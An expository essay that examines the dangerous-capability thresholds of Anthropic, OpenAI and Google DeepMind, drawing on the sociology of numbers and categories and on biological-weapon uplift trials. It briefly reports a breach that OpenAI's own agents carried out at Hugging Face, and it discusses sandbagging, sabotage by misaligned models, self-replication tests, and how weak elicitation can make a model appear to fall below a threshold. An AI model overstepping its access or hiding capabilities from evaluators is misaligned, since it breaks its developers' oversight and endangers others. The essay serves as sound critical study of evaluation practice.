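# How dangerous-capability thresholds became routine in AI companies' testing, and whether they can be revised

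## What dangerous-capability thresholds are, and how sociologists study categories and numbers

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort these systems partly by the harm they could help cause. A company writes a description, called a capability threshold, of an ability that would worry it, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It tests new models for signs of that ability and promises stronger protections, or a different decision about release, if it finds them. Anthropic published the first set of thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published their own.

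A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months as newer ones surpass it. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. Testers look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, which can be sets of questions, exercises on a computer, or trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require robust new protections. These protections, called safeguards, include filters on what users may ask, limits on who gets access, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the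 learned numbers needed to run it. Some companies rank their thresholds or safeguards in levels called tiers. A safety framework is the published document that sets out a company's thresholds and the safeguards they require.

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. If Anthropic concludes that a new model has this ability, it can still sell the model, but it has undertaken to run it behind classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. It also controls which trusted users may work without the classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and maintains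 a set of security controls. These measures should block requests for help growing and dispersing a pathogen, with little noticeable effect on a student who has a chemistry question.

Almost every word of the description is open to judgement, including how much help is "significant" and how basic a "basic background" is. The threshold specifies no test or score, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed it. A rule-out is a finding that a model falls clearly short of the threshold. When testers cannot show this, a company may still treat the model as having reached the threshold, which is a precautionary designation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in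 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments.

### The thresholds now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Besides the one on helping people with little training, there is one on novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A third covers misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies to models that organisations rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by the model could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large,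 first-rate research teams, and for now Anthropic judges it on AI research alone. On 10 November 2026 the company told the US securities regulator that it had met this fourth threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-credited to a bot. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relays the news site Gizmodo, gives the same account. For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry measures on its own. The first version of the policy was stricter in form. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic tied each capability level to required protections, called an AI Safety Level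 (ASL), and promised to pause if it could not put them in place. The company still uses the abbreviation, but only for protections it already runs.

The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical tier. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post introducing this version, defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Models at High need adequate safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research areas where it is still working out how harm might occur and how to test for it. The list includes long-range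 autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The company has been rewriting the framework since at least August 2026, when Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the work.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, beneath some of them. The company introduced this tier on 17 April 2026, in a note added to the post that had presented the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level, where the risk is significant but not yet critical, triggers proportionate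 assessment and mitigation. Version 3.0 had covered machine-learning research, misalignment and misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation of people. In version 3.1 the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks. The new standard starts from Level 2 on a five-step scale for protecting model weights, devised by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

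The frameworks overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. All of them cover biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Cyberattack is a separate category at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but is not one of Anthropic's four thresholds. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of possible critical dangers after OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related category, from its own. People in each company decided which harms deserved their own category, and no measurement of a model could settle the differences between their lists. Sociologists and historians were studying decisions of this kind long before AI companies existed.

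### Ideas from the study of numbers and categories

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, is the standard treatment of commensuration, one of the central ideas in this field. Commensuration means turning different qualities into positions on one common scale. Injury schedules in workers' insurance, for example, assign a certain number of weeks' pay to the loss of a thumb and a larger number to the loss of an eye. A schedule makes claims quick to settle and easy to compare, but it leaves out whatever does not fit, such as the fact that the thumb belonged to a violinist. In *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008), Espeland and Stevens distinguish numbers that only label things, like the number on a bus, from numbers that relate things to each other as more or less. The second kind takes a great deal of work to produce, and people tend to forget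 that work once the numbers are in use.

OpenAI's tiers commensurate in this sense. Help with a pathogen and skill at breaking into computers have little in common, but a model can be rated High in either, and a manager can then ask of both whether the safeguards are good enough. The scale is crude, though, because nobody can say how far apart High and Critical are, or whether Critical in cybersecurity is as bad as Critical in biology. Anthropic ran into the same trouble. It had committed to defining the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below, but dropped the commitment in March 2025. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

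*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian of science Theodore Porter, suggests one reason a company might want a scale. Officials whose standing is secure can rely on their own judgement, but those whom outsiders distrust turn to fixed rules and calculation, because it is hard to accuse someone of favouritism when they followed the procedure. One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 Congress required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. The Corps made its methods of cost-benefit analysis steadily more uniform and explicit because it faced stronger opposition from railways, power companies and rival agencies, not because dams had become easier to measure.

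Porter's explanation seems to fit an AI company that tests its own product before selling it. A sceptical public is more likely to accept a statement that the model scored below the line than a statement that the company's experts felt comfortable. The fit is imperfect, however, because Anthropic has at times moved away from fixed tests and towards judgement. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement for an argued case that a model is far enough from each threshold. In February 2026 it conceded that ruling out one threshold, on AI research, had come to need assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic 2026). Porter's account implies that such a move hurts a distrusted company, so the more likely explanation is that the fixed tests had stopped working.

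*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, focuses on classifications that people have stopped noticing, whereas Porter's engineers knew they were using numbers. A doctor filling in a death certificate, for example, works within the causes of death on an international list. The early list had about 200 causes, which Bowker and Star attribute to the limited space on the census sheets then in use. Health statistics and much else came to depend on the list, so changing one entry meant making changes in many other places. Bowker and Star treat such a classification as infrastructure, which people depend on daily and notice mainly when it breaks down. A category like this is entrenched, meaning that it is hard to change because other rules, tests and habits depend on it. A capability threshold starts at the opposite extreme, as a sentence that people in a company have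 argued over. It would be becoming infrastructure if testers opened a report template that already had a biology heading and no longer wondered why it was there.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt much of their formal structure because governments, professions or competitors expect it. When that structure fits the work badly, organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting what people do differ from the formal rules. A school, for example, keeps exact records of who teaches which grade and with what certificate, but seldom inspects lessons. Nobody need be lying for this to continue, since the teachers do teach, the school keeps its accreditation, and everyone assumes good faith. A safety framework could work the same way if a company published one under pressure from governments and investors while its executives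 went on deciding about releases on other grounds.

In the same body of work, institutionalisation is the process by which a practice becomes routine, expected and hard to abandon. Reactivity is when people change their behaviour because others measure or rank them, as when law schools adjust their admissions to climb a magazine's rankings.

### Paper, daily work and decisions

Because decoupling is possible, three similar claims about thresholds need to be kept separate. The weakest is that a threshold exists on paper. A stronger claim is that staff organise their daily work around it. The strongest is that it leads a company to make decisions it would not otherwise have made. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

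METR counted twelve company policies with provisions on accountability and twelve with provisions on how to update the policy. Eight included conditions for halting development, and only seven covered elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A company can therefore have a threshold for an ability but no rule about how hard testers must look for it. Anyone with the documents can check counts like these, but they show only what companies have promised, not whether they kept those promises.

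Anthropic's account of its first year under its own policy provides some evidence that the policy affected testers' daily work, though not in the way its drafters had wanted. The original text required a full round of evaluations every three months. Anthropic later explained that this schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods, and it changed the interval to six months.

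Anthropic also published a list of ways it had fallen short of its policy. Testers had finished one round three days late. In one domain, they had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold margin that the policy called for between a tested model and a dangerous one. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

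These lapses are decoupling on a small scale. The three-day delay is arguably good news, because such a short delay would go unrecorded unless someone treated the deadline as real. The missing elicitation is more serious, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Anthropic chose which lapses to report and graded their importance itself, so the list shows that the rules influenced the work, but not how much.

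Claims about decisions are harder to support, because they depend on what would have happened without the threshold. In August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical tier in cybersecurity, OpenAI brought in new monitoring, whose overhead Constantin put at about 20% of computing. The threshold may have prompted this, but OpenAI was also dealing with a breach that its own agents had carried out the month before at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It might well have added more monitoring even without a threshold.

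Anthropic's November filing presents the reverse difficulty, because the company declared a threshold met while it was still, in the words that Zinner quotes, "evaluating the implications". The policy lists planned measures for that threshold, including far more extensive logging of the company's own AI development. But some of the planned work had begun months before the determination. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched its planned security research projects. To know what the determination changed, a reader has to separate the measures it prompted from those that were coming anyway.

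### What the evidence can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders know about how companies use these thresholds comes from documents that the companies write. Frameworks and their changelogs give the rules and the stated reasons for changing them. A system card, the report that a company publishes with a model, contains test results and threshold decisions for that model. A risk report, published periodically, presents an argument about how much risk a company's models pose as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its argument about misalignment with eight numbered claims, several of which use graded terms such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". It also has a section on the limits of the argument and another in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

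A reader can follow such an argument step by step, except where the company has redacted it. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to sharing the full text with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version misleads. It guarantees a complete outside review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are large enough to stop an outsider from judging the conclusions. METR, an outside organization that read the unredacted section on AI research in the August report, thought the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, according to Zinner.

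Anthropic also invited METR to conduct a longer review, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR examined internal data over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed staff. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies do give it access to their models. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. That may well be right, but readers have to take METR's word on the points where the detail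 matters most.

METR mainly asked how fast Anthropic's research was moving and how much of that speed came from AI, so its interviews bear on one threshold. METR did not use them to study how a testing team handles a worrying result in biology, or what happens in the days between that result and a release.

Sociologists usually study the gap between rules and everyday practice through interviews designed for that purpose, or through ethnography, in which a researcher spends months alongside people at work. The company documents and reviews described above are poor substitutes for such studies. A system card includes the results that testers kept, but usually doesn't mention the tests they dropped. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, but the policy doesn't show who argued against a finding, how long the argument lasted,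 or whether the launch date was already set when the results came in. Without fieldwork, claims about how thresholds shape daily work have to rest on what the companies, and the reviewers they let in, have chosen to publish.

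## How a feared harm becomes a threshold, and a threshold becomes a test

### The first tests and proposals

Testing for dangerous capabilities began before any company had published a threshold. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examine whether the model could, without human help, copy itself onto other computers and gather the resources to keep running. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) called this evaluation preliminary and the danger speculative, and relayed the conclusion that GPT-4 probably could not do this yet.

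Which dangers were tested depended a good deal on who did the testing. Beth Barnes led the ARC team, then called ARC Evals and later METR. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, she said she wanted someone to check whether such systems were safe before companies built them, and certainly before the systems had internet access. Her interviewer described the team's focus as models that might try to seize power on their own. OpenAI had also recruited more than 50 outside experts, and it listed twelve areas of risk it had explored, including privacy, false statements, economic effects, cybersecurity and weapons. It acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. Weapons and cybersecurity later became capability thresholds, but privacy did not.

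Two months later, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes set out a general programme in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, political strategy, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They also distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Capability thresholds were later based on the same simplification, which lets testers examine only a model's abilities, without predicting who will misuse it or how often.

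*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published under its old name in September 2023, attached consequences to the tests. A company with such a policy states in advance which abilities it can handle with its current protections, how it will look for abilities beyond those, and what it will do if it finds them, up to and including pausing development. METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a conditional promise would require little of a company if the danger never appeared. The approach depends on accurate tests, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

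Anthropic's policy took effect a week before METR published its proposal, but the idea had come from METR. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and, in a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, credited the Alignment Research Center with suggesting such policies. METR's two examples were autonomous replication and help with biological weapons. Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold covered autonomous replication and catastrophic misuse, starting with biological weapons.

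Anthropic added numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which tell laboratories what precautions to take with dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next level of danger, while Anthropic left ASL-4 for later. Anthropic pointed out that the comparison fails at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels include specific pathogens that a committee can study before it writes the rules, whereas nobody had yet built the AI systems. It compared writing rules for such systems to building an aeroplane while flying it.

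Borrowing from biosafety levels also made it less clear whether a level describes a set of precautions or the model that needs them. A biosafety level refers to the precautions, and Anthropic intended "ASL-3" in the same sense. But it acknowledged in a footnote that people would find it convenient to call a model "an ASL-3 model" if its abilities called for those precautions. This looser usage makes a company's decision about protections sound like a measured property of the model.

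### From a frightening story to a worded threshold

People turn a feared harm into a test result through a series of choices. They pick a scenario, word a threshold, find a task that can stand in for the real harm, set a pass mark, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, add a margin for error and, finally, weigh all the evidence. Each choice makes the problem more manageable but leaves out part of the original fear.

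In METR's scenario for biological weapons, someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon today, but few people have that expertise. A future model might supply it by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work in detail. This scenario leads to a threshold based on help to untrained people, while a scenario in which a government programme gets its results sooner leads to a different threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) uses both scenarios, with ASL-3 concerning people with basic technical backgrounds and ASL-4 concerning moderately resourced state programmes. The division is sensible, but it comes from a judgement about attackers, not from a natural division in the model's abilities.

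The size of the harm is also a matter of convention. Shevlane and colleagues suggested tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a mark of extreme risk. Anthropic's first policy used a similar dollar figure but only thousands of deaths. Neither threshold came from a finding about AI. Both keep attention on very large events, but they exclude an attack that kills two hundred people.

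The wording of the threshold changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Anthropic described a model whose availability would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, which it expected to come first from non-state attackers. By the time it tested Opus 4, the threshold had more or less its present wording, about significant help for people with a basic technical background. Testers can work with the newer wording because they can recruit people with science degrees and see how they do. But the newer wording leaves out how many people would want to try. The 2023 wording covered that, at least nominally, because risk depends on the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success.

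"Help" also needs a point of comparison. Under its first policy, Anthropic compared the model with search engines and textbooks, and ruled out comparison with other companies' advanced models. Without that exclusion, two companies could each justify releasing a dangerous model on the ground that the other's was just as dangerous. For Opus 4, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

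A fixed baseline works well for holding a company responsible for its own product, but less well for forecasting harm. An attacker in 2025 could choose among several capable models, so removing one might have made little difference to what he could do. The two purposes diverge a little more each year. Anthropic did leave one way to relax a threshold, by allowing that a model might drop back a level if defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available by other means.

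### Proxy tasks, pass marks and margins

Testers check for the threshold with a proxy task instead of asking science graduates to build a weapon. The task resembles the harmful activity closely enough to be informative and is safe enough to run.

The replication tests clearly show the gap between a feared ability and the tasks used to test for it. METR's report *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined the ability as acquiring resources, creating copies of oneself and adapting to novel challenges "in the wild". In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the test tasks included loading an open-source language model through a cloud account that the testers had supplied, and some simple programming for a fraud. These tasks include copying but mostly leave out earning the money to pay for the computers. Adapting to novel challenges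 is hard to include even in principle, because testers can only list challenges they have already thought of.

Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company ran its own tests only for biological ones. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks and on the US Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological risks, and the department shared only high-level results. For biology, Anthropic used several proxies: multiple-choice and open questions, long computer-based tasks that the model carried out by itself, conversations between the model and weapons experts, and a trial with human participants.

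A proxy needs a pass mark before its results can indicate whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's first policy set the mark at a 50% success rate across a list of replication tasks. It is hard to say why danger should begin at 50%, though half is a natural place to draw a line. A model that copied itself in one of every ten attempts, and could try a thousand times, might be more dangerous than one that always succeeded but could try only once.

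OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 0% over 100 trials on its replication tasks, and added that the model had completed some of the substeps. The 0% score is easier to compare with a threshold, but the completed substeps are better evidence of how far the model is from being dangerous.

Anthropic partly addressed this problem by using two cutoff scores instead of one. On its long virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled out ASL-3, a score over 80% counted as a sign that the model had reached it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Anthropic designed most of its tests only to rule a threshold out. It says tests that can establish that a model has crossed a threshold are much harder and more complex, because they typically involve trials with people. So a company can fairly easily show that a weak model is below a threshold, but has much more trouble determining whether a stronger model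 has crossed it.

All of these scores also depend on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting could significantly improve its results. A test can therefore establish only a minimum for what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could set a true upper limit on a generative model's capabilities. It handled the problem with another convention, under which a model counted as ASL-3 if it reached the threshold after further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. This definition does not cover capabilities that someone who stole the weights could reach only by spending more.

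To test Opus 4, Anthropic used versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, gave them specialist tools, and rewrote the prompts after studying where the model had failed. These steps were reasonable, but they didn't guarantee the highest score. On one virology task, the finished models meant for customers scored higher than the versions without refusal training.

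Because models improve during training, Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning before a model reached the threshold. Its 2023 policy called for new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing it would have taken to train the model without improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. If a model fell just short of the trigger at one check, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, to two-thirds of the danger level, which would leave the company time to react.

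The arithmetic is sound, but the margin is measured in computing, while the danger depends on what a model can do. Computing is a fair stand-in for ability if the two grow steadily together. Shevlane and colleagues warned that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, and a sudden jump of that sort could use up the whole margin between two checks.

The last step is expert judgement. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Anthropic's models. Anthropic set no fixed pass mark for this step and asked them whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would "meaningfully increase" the risk of harmful use. The threshold had started with the word "significantly", and much of the work in between was an attempt to replace it with something more precise, yet the process still ends with "meaningfully". That is understandable, because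 somebody has to decide what mixed results add up to, but it means that the pass marks inform the decision and don't settle it.

### Should companies limit risk instead?

An early step in this chain leaves out the likelihood of harm, and no later step restores it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether companies should set limits on risk directly. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have similar limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of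 the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds could align companies' conduct with society's concerns and help them allocate safety resources consistently across different dangers. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for executives to decide, once a model is finished, that its level of risk is acceptable. And because a risk threshold lets companies choose how to stay under it, they are less likely to lock themselves into protections chosen too early.

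Their main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They add that a company with a limit to stay under has a reason to produce low estimates, and that someone must decide how much harm to accept for how much benefit. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits on risk.

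A threshold that mentions only uplift doesn't capture how much risk a model adds, because the added risk also depends on how likely attacks are to succeed without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that multiplies their chances by 2.5 adds 0.00015 successful attacks a year, or about one every 6,700 years. If the chance without AI is instead one in 1,000, the same model adds 0.015 successful attacks a year, or about one every 67 years. The uplift is the same in both cases, but the added risk is a hundred times greater in the second.

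The same example shows why companies avoid risk thresholds. An aviation regulator can compare its estimates with a long record of flights. There is no such record of AI-assisted biological attacks to show whether one in 100,000 or one in 1,000 is closer to the truth. A company could therefore move its estimate across most limits by changing an assumption that nobody could check.

The claim that capabilities are easier to assess than risks is truer of some capabilities than others. Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model can load another model onto a server. Whether a model can "significantly help" a science graduate also depends on the graduate. Testing this requires human participants, a control group, and a task that resembles the real one, and the result may change as people get better at using the model. Novice-uplift thresholds are called capability thresholds, but they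 have some of the difficulties that Koessler and colleagues associate with risk.

In practice, the two kinds of threshold have also been hard to keep apart. In the policy in force when it released Opus 4, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". It derived the uplift thresholds for its human trial from an analysis of how much uplift a model could provide while keeping risk acceptable. This is close to the arrangement that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but Anthropic published the uplift factors in the system card without publishing the amount of risk they represented. Outsiders could therefore check whether a model was below a threshold but had no way to judge whether that threshold was set at the right level.

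### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic had good reason to run trials with people. In an account of its work on biological risk, it argued that it needed to know more than how well a model performs on a quiz, and that the fair comparison was with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, listed only one trial, which was Anthropic's.

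For the Opus 4 round, Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and put them in groups of eight to ten. Each participant had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. Anthropic reported these averages, and calculated uplift by dividing a group's score by the control group's:

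| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had estimated that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. Opus 4's result was 2.53×, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8× limit to rule out ASL-3 and released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution.

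That caution was justified on statistical grounds alone. With so few people in each group, the averages are rough. The system card doesn't explain the ±13 points, and the most favourable reading is that they describe how much individuals differed from each other. Even then, by a rough calculation with nine people in each group, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8× to 3.6×. If the ±13 points are the uncertainty in the averages, the range is wider still. The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If the people with only the internet had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of 2.86×, which is over the threshold.

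The upper mark, a 5× uplift, was out of reach in this trial however dangerous the model. A perfect plan scores 100% and the control group averaged 25%, so the largest uplift any model could show was 4×. Anthropic also gave the mark as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, because a group that starts from 25% can gain only 75. It makes more sense as a score of 80%, which the Opus 4 group missed by 17 points. A threshold that looks reasonable in a threat analysis can therefore mean little in a particular test. This doesn't suggest bad faith, because Anthropic could not have known beforehand how well the control group would do.

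The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4's best score in five attempts at one of the long virology tasks was 0.83, above the 80% mark for a sign of danger. It scored 0.72 on the other task, in the middle zone. The Deloitte experts noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the human trial, including those with Opus 4, also had at least one critical failure, so a plan could earn 63% of the marks and still not work.

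Sonnet 4's virology scores, 0.55 and 0.635, also fell in the zone that was supposed to call for more evaluation. The group that used it in the human trial had worked with an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one released. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because of its lower uplift and the experts' view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. That may well have been correct, but it was a judgement about the evidence as a whole, since Opus 4 had scored in the same zone on the same test and was classified differently.

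The larger doubt is whether someone who can write a plan for a weapon could also build it. Anthropic described text-based trials as substantially weaker proxies for real weapons development, which also requires hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It applied a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative. The company was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much a lack of laboratory skill would hold someone back. In June 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised the same doubt about such tests in general.

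### The same question in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began a few weeks after the Opus 4 release and tested this doubt. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions each in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone and without instructions towards five goals that together resembled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each had come from.

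The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. They included the Claude Opus 4 series, so participants in this trial could consult the model that had produced an uplift of 2.53× on a written task.

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, and also with their more than doubling it.

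Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not proof that the models were useless to novices.

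The finer measurements suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks down into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of them. They also pooled the results using a statistical model chosen after they saw how few people had finished, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. As with GPT-4o's replication score, counting only complete successes had hidden most of the partial progress.

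Pass marks were conventions here too, even in a trial with registered plans and blinded graders. On the second day, the organisers added an easier standard for handling small volumes of liquid because so few people were meeting the original. After the sessions ended, but before anyone knew which results belonged to which group, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount. They had sound practical reasons for both changes, and the original marks would have left even fewer passes to compare.

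Part of the reason the models helped so much with a plan and so little in the laboratory seems to be that a plan is made of text, and producing text is what language models do best. The laboratory records fit this explanation. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to have asked for the right ones, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. A novice can't easily spot an error like that, which would lose some marks in a graded plan but can set laboratory work back by a week. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, opinions of AI's usefulness fell among the people who had it and rose among those who didn't.

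The two trials can only be compared loosely, because they differed in almost everything else. Anthropic's participants had two days and received partial credit. The laboratory participants had eight weeks and, on the main measure, had to succeed completely. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, so they did not test the planning and acquisition that made up Anthropic's task. An attacker would have to do that as well as the laboratory work. The laboratory result therefore doesn't refute the 2.53× figure, but it is a reason not to read such figures as estimates of how much more likely a novice is to end up with a weapon.

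The trial also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious about Opus 4. The company had said only that it could not rule the threshold out, and the trial doesn't rule it out either, because it could easily have missed a doubling. The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 is just under Anthropic's mark of 2.8, but that isn't enough for a pass, because the estimate describes average uplift on single tasks, for people with four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

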